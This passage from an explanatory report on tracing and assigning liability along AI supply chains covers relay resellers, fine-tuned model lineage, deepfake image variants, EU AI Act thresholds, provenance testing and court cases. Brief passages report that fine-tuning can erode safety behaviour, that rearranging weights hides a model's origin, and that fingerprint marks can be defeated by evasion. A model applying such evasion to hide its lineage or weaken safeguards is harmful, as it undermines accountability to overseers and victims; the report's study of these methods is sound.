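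Sellers who advertise are easy to find, and some of the relays are on American servers, within reach of American law. But Team Cymru found the first 10,867 relays on 457 networks, and no hosting company hosted more than about 11% of them, so a crackdown on one host would leave most of them running.

Others would start with the companies that distil American models. An article in Just Security recommends placing these companies on the Entity List and sanctioning them under emergency economic powers. A large AI company has more to lose from sanctions than a reseller who can reopen under a new name. But these measures would do little about customers who use relays for fraud or for ordinary work. Investigators might also still need the relays' records to prove that a particular company was behind the queries.

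Bans on supply may only shift demand to other sellers. Restrictions that keep Chinese customers out of official channels help create the market for relays, and a customer whose relay closes can buy from another. Another Lawfare article argues that Entity List designations, sanctions and prosecutions cannot change incentives in China, such as Beijing's computing vouchers. The Atlantic Council warns that controls on named companies and countries already lag behind the market. It still supports export controls, but wants policy to cover subsidiaries and resellers too.

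None of these writers measures how many customers give up when a seller disappears. If most customers only want cheap access, a crackdown that raises prices could put many off, whereas a company determined to copy a leading model will pay more and keep looking. A wider effort may soon provide some evidence. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* reports that the American government and American developers clamped down in November on methods that Chinese companies had used to build their models. Governments have also proposed making cloud companies verify their customers, which would affect the servers that relays run on.

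Suspending a relay can also make its customers harder to trace. While the relay's account is open, the AI company can watch its requests and look for patterns that separate one customer from another. After a suspension, those customers may reappear in another pool under a different account, or download a model and run it where no provider can see them. The company should therefore keep the suspended account's records, because a later investigator may have no other evidence of what the relay's customers did.

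## Fine-tuned models and what is lost between versions

The developer of an open-weight model, one that anyone can download, has no logs of how people use the copies. An investigator tracing a harm therefore has to rely on the model file and the records that came with it. Those records tend to become less complete as people change the model and pass it on.

Suppose the software firm in the housing example had downloaded a model instead of buying access to one. A developer publishes a base model, and a university group fine-tunes it (trains it further) on past benefit decisions. A hobbyist merges the fine-tuned model with one that is good at summarising, by averaging their weights. Someone else compresses the merged model to run on a cheaper machine and uploads it to Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models. The firm builds its scoring tool on that copy.

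| Step | What it changes | What may travel with the file | What may get lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Some or all of the weights | The base model's name, if the uploader enters it | Warnings from the base developer's tests |
| Merging | All the weights | The names of both parents | Which parent a behaviour came from |
| Compressing | The precision of each weight | A link to the full-size version | Assurance that earlier test results still hold |
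| Hosting | Nothing in the file | The uploader's account name and a licence label | What people do with the model after downloading it |
| Building an application | The instructions and data around the model | The model's name in the program's code | Licence terms and the model's history |

A model with 7 billion weights takes up 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 3.5 gigabytes at 4 bits. The smaller copy usually gives similar answers, but its file no longer matches the original. The simplest way to identify a file is to hash its contents and compare the result with the hash of a known file. Changing even one weight produces a completely different hash, so hashes cannot show that one model came from another.

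Some records, such as the description of the model's architecture, survive because the model will not run without them. A model will run without its licence, its test results or the name of the model it was fine-tuned from, so these survive only if each uploader takes care to pass them on.

Later training can also weaken a model's safety behaviour, even when the task is unrelated to safety, as Betley, Tan and colleagues found in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025).

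### Family trees and licences

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected the public records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. Uploaders can tag a model with the name of its parent, and the researchers used these tags to draw family trees. IBM's Granite 3.1 had 146 recorded descendants, in a tree of five generations. Some lineages ran to nearly 40 generations.

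A parent model's card, the document that describes what the model is for and how well it works, was on average about twice as long as its child's. About 30% of derived models had cards containing a phrase such as "automatically generated". Derived models also tended to have fewer languages listed than their parents, often only English. In the housing chain, the developer might include a warning about translated documents in its card, while only English is listed on the compressed copy's card.

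The licence differed between parent and child models in 15% of 320,065 pairs. If the risk of a change were the same and independent at every hand-off, a licence would have a 44% chance of remaining unchanged after five. In practice the risk is uneven, because most changes ran from restrictive licences towards permissive ones, which allow almost any use. Google's licence for its Gemma models bans certain uses and has a flow-down clause that extends those bans to derivatives. Yet when a Gemma model's child had a different licence, it was most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which contains the bans.

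Laufer and colleagues could count only the links that uploaders had recorded. A fine-tuned model without a tag naming its parent looks like the start of a new family, so the family trees leave out models from the least careful uploaders, and the true losses are probably larger than those measured.

In *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025), Jewitt, Li and colleagues followed licences one step further, into applications. They searched public code on GitHub for popular models, confirmed that the code loaded them, and compared licences across 362,424 links between a model and an application. In 35.5% of these, the application's licence conflicted with the model's, usually because it dropped restrictions. Some models had licences written specifically for machine learning, which may ban certain uses, such as military ones. Only 0.4% of the applications using these models had a licence of the same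 kind.

The 35.5% figure depends heavily on what counts as a conflict. Under the EU's licence compatibility table, which was designed for ordinary software, the rate was only 3.2%. The higher figure is a better guide to how often restrictions on use disappear, but it isn't a count of broken contracts. An application that loads a model by name from Hugging Face may contain no copy of it, so its author could argue that they didn't have to pass on the model's restrictions. Most of the conflicts also look like carelessness, since in 86.4% of them the researchers' software found a licence that would have satisfied the model's terms.

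Even permissive licences require people to keep the licence text and the copyright notice. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) found that 95.8% of the permissively labelled models it examined lacked the full licence text. Of the applications using models that did have complete notices, only 5.75% kept them. Tracing is harder without the copyright notice, because it names whoever holds the rights to the model.

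### What a later developer inherits

*AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) describes these chains as directed graphs. Each model or dataset is a point, with an arrow to anything made from it. In the housing chain, arrows run from the base model and the past benefit decisions to the university's model. Arrows then run from the university's model and the summarising model to the merged model.

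Connections between a model's ancestors can lie beyond its developer's accountability horizon. If the summarising model came from the same base model as the other half of the merged model, both halves could share a weakness without the software firm knowing. The firm could not discover this by taking the merged model apart. Hopkins and colleagues compare a trained model to a blended soup, because nobody can separate what each ancestor contributed.

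They also analyse what happens when a base developer builds in a property and someone else then fine-tunes the model. In their simplified version, the base model computes features of its input, φ₁(x) to φ_N(x), multiplies each by a weight and adds up the results:

f_p(x) = Σ φᵢ(x)wᵢ

Fine-tuning keeps the features but replaces the weights w with new ones, r:

f_v(x) = Σ φᵢ(x)rᵢ

Say the base developer trained its model so that scores barely depend on whether a document is a translation, and let ε_p be the strongest dependence that remains. Let ε_v be the same quantity after fine-tuning. The university group, meanwhile, wants scores that barely depend on the applicant's age, and η_v is the strongest dependence on age that remains in its model. Under the theorem's assumptions:

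(ε_v / ε_p) · C₅ ≤ ‖r‖ ≤ η_v · C₆

Here ‖r‖ is the overall size of the new weights, and C₅ and C₆ are constants that depend on the models and the constraints.

Fine-tuning can undo the base developer's work, because ε_v can still be much larger than ε_p. But this requires large weights, which require a large η_v. Suppose C₅ is 1, C₆ is 50 and ε_p is 0.01. If fine-tuning raises the dependence on translation, ε_v, to 0.2, the new weights must have a size of at least 20, so the dependence on age, η_v, must be at least 0.4. If the base developer had allowed an ε_p of 0.1, the minimum η_v would be only 0.04. The base developer's choice of ε_p therefore limits what the university group can achieve, even when fine-tuning reverses its effect on translation.

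To test this, the researchers trained more than 10,000 small image classifiers to tell land birds from water birds. The classifiers could rely on the background instead of the bird, since water birds usually appeared over water. The researchers penalised the base models to varying degrees for treating the two backgrounds differently, then applied separate penalties during fine-tuning. The stronger the penalty on the base model, the more accuracy the fine-tuned model lost for a given level of fairness. The base model's penalty also mattered more than the kind of fairness the researchers chose for fine-tuning.

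The experiments retrained only the last layer of each classifier, which probably exaggerates the base model's influence, and they did not test language models or safety behaviour. They still give a reason to doubt both parties if each blames the other. The developer cannot use its own test results to vouch for a fine-tuned version, and the university group cannot assume that its model's faults are all its own or all inherited.

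They also show that when each firm in a chain explains only its own model's part in a decision, the possible error in the combined explanation grows exponentially with the number of models. In simulations with small neural networks, people who followed the combined explanation had to change more about themselves to get a different decision than people who had an explanation of the whole system. The tenant could face this problem if the firm told her how to lower her score.

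### Image models that depict real people

Good records don't help if nobody acts on them. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) reports 34,439 model versions that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a site for sharing image models. These versions were downloaded about 14.9 million times between November 2022 and the end of 2024, and almost all were made to produce realistic pictures of a particular person. Some of those people were not well known, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

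About 80% of these variants used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones. Makers could produce a variant from as few as 20 photographs in about 15 minutes, using a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory.

The researchers also hand-labelled more than 15,000 variants of two popular model families, Stable Diffusion and Flux. Of the 2,083 that depicted real people, 96% depicted women. Many of the Civitai variants had tags or descriptions hinting at sexual images, but the researchers did not generate any pictures, so they could not say how people used the variants.

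An investigator could often have learned a variant's subject, uploader and base model from a single web page. One account had uploaded 975 of the variants. Hugging Face banned content published without the consent of the people represented in it, but still hosted almost 200 of the variants the researchers had labelled. Civitai banned sexual depictions of real people on its pages, but a variant could comply if its sample pictures were not sexual, whatever its users went on to make.

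Gorwa and Veale (2023), in *Moderating Model Marketplaces*, describe Hugging Face as a potential "chokepoint" for AI policy. Hosting sites can remove files, and Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025. Two months later, the news site 404 Media reported that users had moved more than 5,000 of these models to Hugging Face.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, usually the organisation that develops it and puts it on the EU market. The Act does not specify when someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of the new version. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a modifier as a provider if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the risk of large-scale harm from the most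 capable models). One indication of such a change is that the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

Take a base model with 70 billion weights that took 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. One third of that is 10²⁴. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight for each token, a word or part of a word, so the developer used about 7.1 trillion tokens. If the university group fine-tunes all the weights on 100 million tokens, roughly 750 books' worth of text, it uses:

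6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × 10⁸ = 4.2 × 10¹⁹ operations

This is about 0.0014% of the original training, and the group would have to do nearly 24,000 times as much to reach the threshold. Because the model stays the same size, that would take about a third as much text as the original training, or 2.4 trillion tokens. Few groups that fine-tune models have close to that much text.

The deepfake variants are even further from qualifying. A graphics card doing 300 trillion operations a second would do 2.7 × 10¹⁷ operations in 15 minutes. If each of the 34,439 Civitai variants took that many, making all of them would take 9.3 × 10²¹ operations, which is still below the lowest threshold in the guidelines.

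That lowest threshold applies to modifiers who don't know and can't estimate how much computing power was used to train the original model. It is a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ if the original is a model with systemic risk. Assuming the 70-billion-weight model isn't one, the threshold would be 3.3 × 10²² for a modifier without its records, 30 times lower than for a modifier with them, so missing records can change who counts as a provider.

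The European Commission (2025) acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the test and describes it as mainly forward-looking. It also reasons that modifications meeting the test change a model so much that the original developer could not reasonably foresee the new systemic risk. A modifier who meets the test has to document only the modification and the data used for it. If the original model has systemic risk, the heavier duties for such models also apply.

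Computing power is a reasonable measure of how much a modification adds to a model's general abilities, but a poor measure of how dangerous the change is. The test also measures one modification at a time. If five developers in a row each use 10% of the original computing power, together they add 50%, but on a plain reading none of them becomes a provider. The general standard might still apply to a small but drastic change, although the European Commission's *General FAQ* describes modifiers as becoming providers only in exceptional circumstances, when they pass the one-third mark. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

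Another way to become a provider does not depend on computing power. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains that someone who turns an AI system into a high-risk one may become its provider. The housing tool would probably count as high-risk, because it helps decide who receives public benefits.

Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) reports that amendments in 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk uses until December 2027. It describes no change to the one-third test. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models. Answers to common questions from the Commission's AI Office, which CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* summarises, indicate that responsibility may depend on who controls the resulting system as well as on how much someone has changed the model.

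The amendments also ban AI systems made to produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and systems that lack reasonable safeguards against producing them. Providers had until 2 December 2026 to comply. The ban has no computing threshold, but it covers AI "systems", and it is less clear how it applies to someone who shares only a small file of extra weights.

### Testing for lineage without records

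If the tags and notices are missing, an investigator can still test whether one model descends from another by comparing their weights, if both files are available. Developers normally start training from random numbers, so two separately trained models are unlikely to have similar weights, whereas a fine-tuned model's weights stay close to its parent's. In *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025), Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues compared all 210 pairs among 21 open-weight models and correctly identified every related pair.

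Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can rearrange its internal parts so that it gives the same answers but its weights no longer line up with the original's. The researchers designed another test that still works after this rearrangement, though it can't give an exact probability of error. Comparing weights also fails after distillation, because the two models may have no weights in common.

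When an investigator can see only a model's answers, as with a model behind an app, they can check whether those answers match another model's more often than an unrelated model's would. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) tested this method on more than 600 models with up to 4 billion weights. Of the models the test flagged as descendants of another model, 90–95% were, and it found 80–90% of all the descendants.

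Searching an entire hosting site would produce a larger share of false alarms, because most of the models would be unrelated. Say 100 of 10,000 models descend from a faulty base model, and the test finds 85 of them but also flags 1% of the rest. It would flag 99 unrelated models, so more than half of its hits would be wrong. Extensive further training can also hide a real relationship, and two unrelated models may look alike if their developers trained them on similar data.

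A developer can prepare for such tests by embedding a mark before release, for example by training the model to give an odd reply to a secret question. An unrelated model is very unlikely to give that reply, so false alarms should be rare. Nasery and colleagues (2025) put 24,576 such marks into a model with 8 billion weights and found that the marks persisted after ordinary fine-tuning. But in later work they completely defeated ten recent marking schemes by acting as a host trying to avoid detection, so marks are more useful for finding careless users than determined ones.

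All three methods are better at identifying a model's ancestor than at identifying who changed it. In the housing chain, a test might show that the scoring tool descends from the developer's base model. It would not reveal the university group, the hobbyist or whoever compressed the file unless the investigator already had their versions to compare.

### Whether the original author should answer for later versions

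Tests tend to lead back to the base model, so its author is often the easiest party to find, and usually has more money than a hobbyist. Many open-source developers think it would be wrong to hold the author responsible on those grounds. The author cannot see who downloads the weights or withdraw them after a problem is found, while a modifier chooses the new training data and usually knows what the new version is for. If authors were responsible for everything others did with their models, universities and small firms might stop publishing weights, and researchers would depend on a few large companies for access.

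The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li opposed SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on very large models, arguing that developers could not predict every use of a model. The bill would have required developers to take reasonable care over fine-tuned versions too, unless someone had spent more than $10 million on the fine-tuning. The governor vetoed it. The European Commission accepts a similar argument about foresight, but only for modifications above the one-third threshold, and the deepfake variants are far below it.

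The argument is strongest for unusual uses. The developer of the base model in the housing chain could hardly have predicted that a hobbyist's merged version would be used to score benefit claims. But under Thompson's standard, whether ignorance is an excuse depends only on whether harm of that kind was probable, not on whether anyone could have predicted the particular case.

When Black Forest Labs released Flux in August 2024, Civitai already hosted thousands of Stable Diffusion variants made to depict real people. By that December, 44% of the new Flux LoRA variants on Civitai were also made to depict real people, according to Hawkins and colleagues. Black Forest Labs could have expected people to make such variants of Flux, though it could not have known whom they would depict.

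Before release, an author can also take steps that nobody can take later, such as leaving sexual images out of the training data, embedding marks, and fine-tuning the model to see how easily its safeguards fail. None of these steps requires tracking downloads or predicting what a particular user will do. A duty to take them would therefore avoid much of the open-source developers' objection, although a small laboratory would still have to spend time and money on the testing. The law on component makers has long had to make a similar distinction between a faulty part and the misuse of a sound one.

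## How the law divides liability along a chain

When a chain of organisations has harmed someone, a court has to decide which of them are liable and how much each must pay. Under a fault rule, a party is liable only if it fell short of reasonable care, as the software firm in the housing example did when it skipped an obvious test. Under strict liability, a party can be liable even if it took reasonable care. Someone hurt by a defective product, for instance, usually has to prove the defect and the harm but not that the maker was careless.

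If liability is several, each party owes only its own share of the damages. If it is joint and several, the victim can collect the full amount from any liable party, which can then try to make the others pay their shares.

### Who pays for an insolvent party

Suppose the scoring tool costs hundreds of tenants $10 million, and a court finds the developer 20% at fault, the benefits agency 30% and the software firm 50%. If all three can pay, they end up paying $2 million, $3 million and $5 million whether liability is several or joint and several. The rules give different results if the software firm is insolvent and pays nothing. (The table ignores the special protections that public bodies often have.)

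| Rule | Developer pays | Agency pays | Tenants lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $2 million | $3 million | $5 million |
| Joint and several, with the firm's share split by fault | $4 million | $6 million | $0 |
| Joint and several, but the developer pays first and can recover only the agency's own share | $7 million | $3 million | $0 |
| Joint and several for financial losses, several for distress | $3.2 million | $4.8 million | $2 million |
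| Strict liability for the software firm alone | $0 | $0 | $10 million |

The figures assume $6 million in financial losses and $4 million for distress. The fourth rule resembles California's. The last row shows that strict liability does nothing for the tenants if the only party it covers has no money. A promise by the software firm to reimburse the agency for damages would be worthless for the same reason.

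Joint and several liability can make a party that did little wrong pay most of the damages. In a 1987 Florida case, a jury found Walt Disney World 1% at fault for an accident on one of its rides, the victim's fiancé 85% and the victim herself 14%. Disney had to pay 86% of the damages. Florida has since abolished joint and several liability in most cases of this kind.

The usual defence of the rule is that somebody has to bear the insolvent party's share, and the other parties were at least partly to blame. They may also have chosen to deal with the insolvent party and could have asked it to carry insurance, though this argument is weaker against the developer of an open-weight model, who doesn't choose who downloads it.

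A party that nobody can identify leaves the same shortfall in compensation as an insolvent one. Under joint and several liability, a developer that has paid the tenants has a financial reason to trace everyone else involved, which encourages it to keep good records beforehand. Under several liability, the tenants have to trace each party themselves, although they have the fewest records.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy

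Character.AI lets people talk to chatbots that play fictional characters and celebrities. Several families sued the company over the suicides of teenage users and other harm to children. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed in principle to settle several of the cases, on undisclosed terms and without admitting liability, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*. On 12 October Character.AI filed for bankruptcy.

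Character.AI, which has filed for bankruptcy, had assets of between $50 million and $100 million, according to Egypt Independent's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026), a reprint of a CNN report. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* puts its debts at more than $50 million. The lawsuits were only one cause of the collapse. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes a filing that blames high costs "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement", and relays a report that the company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month in August. The filings that Bot Mutiny reviewed left open how the bankruptcy would treat the lawsuits.

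A bankruptcy filing generally pauses lawsuits against the company. People it has injured usually become unsecured creditors, who get paid after lenders with collateral and after the costs of the bankruptcy. If $20 million were left for $100 million of unsecured claims, a family owed $10 million would receive $2 million, apart from any insurance.

The claims do not normally follow the business to its new owner either. The *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) describes a sale "free and clear of all liens, claims, interests, and encumbrances", as far as the law allows. On 2 December Character.AI announced that a company called Smirks and Pangs had won the platform with a bid of over $32 million, and that Disney would pay $20 million for a licence and other assets (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). The court was due to consider both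 sales on 7 and 8 December. If it approves them, people with old claims will generally have to seek payment from the sale proceeds, while the new owner will be liable for its own conduct.

The buyer will not receive the accounts or data of users under 18. That protects their privacy, but the chat histories could be the best evidence in a later claim, so somebody needs to keep them securely until the deadline for suing has passed.

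Bankruptcy usually pauses lawsuits only against the bankrupt company, not against its co-defendants. So if Character.AI went bankrupt, it would matter a great deal to anyone it has harmed whether the law also holds its suppliers liable.

### Suppliers and their customers' wrongs

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its two founders and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in February 2024. She alleged that the founders had developed the underlying technology as engineers at Google, that Google had refused to release it for safety reasons, and that Google later supplied their company with computing services it could not have run without.

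Google replied that it had neither made nor distributed the app. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (May 2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let the claims against Google proceed on two theories.

One theory treats Google as the maker of a component. Such a maker is liable if the component was defective and caused the harm, or if the maker played a substantial part in fitting a component into the product and this made the product defective. The judge held that Google would not be a supplier just because the app used technology similar to what Google had made public. But Garcia also alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's design, which was enough at that stage.

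The other theory is that Google aided and abetted Character.AI's wrong. This requires actual knowledge of the wrong and substantial help in committing it. Carelessness or even recklessness in not knowing isn't enough, and routine business services don't count as substantial help. The judge thought that internal Google research on the model's dangers could support an inference that Google actually knew, and that Google had tailored its computing services to Character.AI's needs.

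At this stage the judge had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true. The legal scholar Eric Goldman pointed out, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, that Google might later produce evidence that the early problems had been dealt with, which would undermine the inference that it knew. The parties settled before any court could consider such evidence. The court then dismissed the case and gave them 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Later claimants can use the order's reasoning, but the order did not find Google liable.

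Two weeks after that order, the US Supreme Court made aiding and abetting look harder to prove against a supplier further up a chain. In *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos*, Mexico argued that American gun makers had aided illegal sales by continuing to supply dealers who armed drug cartels. A federal statute protects gun makers from most lawsuits over crimes committed with their guns, so Mexico had to show that the makers had themselves broken gun sale laws, for example by aiding the dealers' crimes.

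The court ruled unanimously against Mexico. A company aids a crime only if it takes part in the crime and wants it to succeed, and Mexico had mostly accused the makers of failing to stop other people. It had not identified particular illegal sales that the makers had helped with. The justices also noted that the makers didn't directly supply any of the dealers Mexico complained about, because they sold to distributors, who sold to the dealers.

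An AI developer that sells through a marketplace could use much of this reasoning in its defense. The defense would be weaker if the developer had tailored its service to the wrongdoer, as Garcia alleged Google had. No statute like the gun makers' protects AI developers, so a claimant can sue them for negligence or for a defective product without proving that they aided anyone.

A vendor can also be liable when it does its customer's job. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, said that employers using Workday's screening software had rejected him for more than 100 jobs. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let him sue Workday as the employers' agent, because he alleged that the employers had given its software their traditional task of rejecting applicants. A spreadsheet that an employer uses to sort candidates would not perform that task. In May 2025 the judge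 let the age discrimination claim proceed on behalf of a large group of older applicants. Neither ruling decided whether Workday had discriminated.

The agency theory depends on the wording of American employment laws, which cover an employer's agents, so it doesn't automatically extend to housing benefits. But liability under it depends on who makes the decision in practice, so a software firm whose scores caseworkers almost never overrule would struggle to argue that it only sold them a tool.

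Some states have begun to legislate on when one party can blame another for AI harms. Since January 2026 a California law, AB 316, has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They may still argue that another party was at fault, so the developer in the housing example can blame the software firm but not the model. A Texas law that took effect the same month bans making or deploying AI with the intent to cause certain harms, including unlawful discrimination. Under that law, a developer is not liable merely because somebody else used its system for a banned purpose.

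California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November 2026, is unlikely to clarify much about how the law divides liability along a chain. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026), the suit concerns OpenAI's own testing, safeguards and public statements, not what a customer did with its models.

### European law

The EU's AI Act puts most duties for a high-risk system on its provider. Under Article 25, another party in the chain becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. If the software firm had sold a general document sorter and the agency had decided to use it to find benefit fraud, the agency would probably have become the provider. The computing test for people who modify general-purpose models is separate from these rules.

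The original provider must then give the new provider the information, technical access and help needed to comply. It can avoid this duty by clearly stating beforehand that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of use could leave the agency with all of a provider's duties and nobody obliged to help it meet them.

Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with the suppliers of its components on what information and help they will give. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, unless the tool is a general-purpose model. In the housing chain, the agreement could require the developer to pass on its test results for translated documents. Under the 2026 amendments, these duties apply from December 2027 to uses such as deciding on benefits, and from August 2028 to AI built into certain regulated products,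 such as toys.

Regulators enforce the AI Act, but it gives a tenant no right to compensation, so victims must seek it under other laws. One is the revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must implement through national laws and which applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, including AI used over the internet, and makes manufacturers strictly liable for defects. When courts decide whether a product was defective, they must consider its reasonably foreseeable use and its ability to keep learning after its sale.

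The directive extends liability along the chain in several ways:

- The maker of a defective component is liable alongside the maker of the finished product if the component went in with the finished product's maker in control. A component can be software or a connected digital service.
- Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control becomes liable as a manufacturer, except for defects in parts the modification did not affect.
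- If a victim cannot identify a responsible company in the EU, a distributor has one month after a request to name one, or to name its own supplier. Otherwise the distributor is itself liable.
- Parties liable for the same damage are jointly and severally liable.

The one-month rule is the closest this law comes to requiring tracing. A reseller that keeps no record of its source takes on the manufacturer's liability, so it has a financial reason to keep one. The rule does not help against a reseller that has vanished, as some sellers of shadow APIs have.

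Victims also get help with evidence. Suppose a patient falls ill after following dangerous advice from a clinic's app. If she presents a plausible case, a court can order the app's maker to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the maker refuses, the court presumes that the app was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if the patient shows that it was likely but the technology makes proving it excessively difficult. But a defendant has to disclose only evidence it has, so the rule helps little if nobody kept the app's logs.

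The directive does not cover a hobbyist who shares a model outside any business, but a company that builds the model into a commercial product can be liable for its defects. The directive also covers only certain kinds of damage, mainly death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and the loss of private property or data. The tenant lost her benefits and her flat, so unless this also made her ill, her loss is purely financial and the directive would not cover it.

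The tenant might have gained more from the AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022 for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under some conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. Without it, she would have to rely on national negligence, discrimination or data protection law, and in many cases find the evidence herself.

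### Responsibilities that reach further than liability

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, are not legally binding, but they cover more of the chain than most liability rules. They distinguish three ways a business can be involved in a harm:

| Involvement | Example | What the business should do |
|---|---|---|
| Causing it | The agency wrongly stops a tenant's payments | Stop, and help put the harm right |
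| Contributing to it | The software firm sells the agency an untested score | Stop contributing, help put the harm right, and press others to change |
| Being directly linked to it | The marketplace sells access to the model behind the score | Press others to change, and consider leaving if that fails |

The principles address businesses, while the agency, as part of the state, has duties under human rights law itself. The phrase "directly linked" is confusing because the link may run through several other organisations. A pension fund can be directly linked to police surveillance through a fund of funds and a venture fund, even if it has never heard of the company that sold the cameras.

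A party's involvement can also change over time. In 2017 the UN human rights office advised that a bank that learns of a client's abuses and takes no reasonable steps over time may come to contribute to them. By this reasoning, the South Yorkshire Pensions Authority's position became more serious after Citizen Lab wrote to it about NSO, depending on how well it followed up Novalpina's answers.

The EU turned some of these ideas into law in its due diligence directive of 2024, which requires large companies to look for and address harm in their supply chains. Downstream, it covers only business partners that distribute, transport or store a company's products on its behalf, not what customers do with those products. Financial firms must examine their suppliers but not the companies they finance, and the directive doesn't cover investment funds.

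A revision in early 2026 limited the directive to the largest companies, which for EU companies means more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover. It also dropped the EU-wide rule on civil liability, leaving compensation to national law, and postponed the duties until July 2029. Even a developer or an investor large enough to be covered would have no duty under the directive to find out about the tenant.

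### Kinds of redress

Liability mostly gives victims money, but they may need something else first. Hopkins and colleagues distinguish recourse, which halts a harm, from repair, which corrects it, and reparation, which compensates for it. They add prevention, which reduces the harm before it occurs.

The tenant's recourse would be an appeal that restarts her payments, which only the agency can grant. Repair might mean correcting her record and getting her a new flat. The software firm would also have to fix its tool so that the next translated file doesn't get the same score, and it might need the developer's help. Any party with enough money could pay reparation.

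Joint and several liability works because money from any liable party can compensate the victim. It can't make the developer restart the tenant's payments or the agency retrain the model. If the software firm goes bankrupt, the developer's payment may cover the tenants' losses, while the faulty tool stays in use at 29 other agencies with nobody left to repair it. Carrying out an order to notify those agencies or withdraw the tool would depend more on having the firm's customer list than on having its money.

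### Whether liability should depend on knowledge

Reed and colleagues, whose research Microsoft funded, would allocate responsibility according to each party's contribution to a risk, its knowledge, its control and its capacity to prevent harm. The developer in the housing example fits these criteria fairly well, since it knew about the problem with translated documents and could easily have passed on a warning, though it had no control over the caseworkers. In *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, Brown (2023) cautions against leaving all responsibility to the firm nearest the customer, because it may be a small business without the power or access to fix a fault in someone else's model. Brown wants regulators to require firms to share information in both directions along the chain.

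If liability requires knowledge, a party can protect itself by not investigating. Suppose a developer makes $300,000 a year from one customer, and there is a 5% chance that the customer's use will cause $10 million in harm. An investigation costing $20,000 would reveal the problem in time for the developer to drop the customer and prevent the harm.

If the developer is liable only for what it actually knows and cares only about profit, it won't check, because not checking costs it nothing, while checking has an expected cost of $35,000 ($20,000 plus a 5% chance of losing $300,000 in profit). If it is also liable for what it should have known, and would owe 20% of the $10 million in damages, not checking has an expected cost of $100,000, so the check is worth paying for. That expected cost rises to $500,000 if the developer might have to cover the full damages because nobody else can pay.

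Existing tests differ a good deal in how they treat a supplier that doesn't look:

| Test | What the supplier must have known | Whether not looking protects it |
|---|---|---|
| Aiding a wrong in American law | That the wrong was happening | Usually |
| Negligence | What a careful supplier would have found out | Only if it had no good reason to look |
| Strict liability for a defective component | Nothing | No |

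American courts limit the protection in the first row. They often treat a defendant as knowing a fact if the defendant believed it was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. But a developer that has never wondered about a customer has no such belief, so it is safer under this test than one that investigated and found something worrying.

A should-have-known test is a better basis for most duties, but someone has to decide how much investigation is reasonable. A developer can test its own model for problems with translated documents, but it can't inspect every agency's files, and tenants would have good reason to object if it tried. A company that releases open weights can check even less. The duty should therefore depend on what a party could have learned with reasonable effort and expense, and without intruding unreasonably on other people's privacy.

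Strict liability avoids that question, but it can make a party pay for harm that no reasonable check would have caught. Blycha and colleagues regard strict liability for whoever deploys an AI agent as an open question, and warn that it could discourage organisations from using agents if they have no practical way to manage or insure the risk.

A should-have-known test is much easier to apply when the supplier has received a warning, because a court can ask what the supplier did next. American gun makers get a kind of warning whenever the authorities ask where they sent a gun found at a crime scene. No comparable system tells AI developers when someone has traced a harm to one of their models.

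## How diverted weapons are traced

Diversion is the movement of goods from an authorised recipient to an unauthorised one. A soldier who sells an army rifle to a militia diverts it, and so does a government that passes on weapons it had promised to keep. People who trace diverted weapons have published their success rates, so their experience gives some idea of what tracing an AI harm would involve.

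### The steps of a trace

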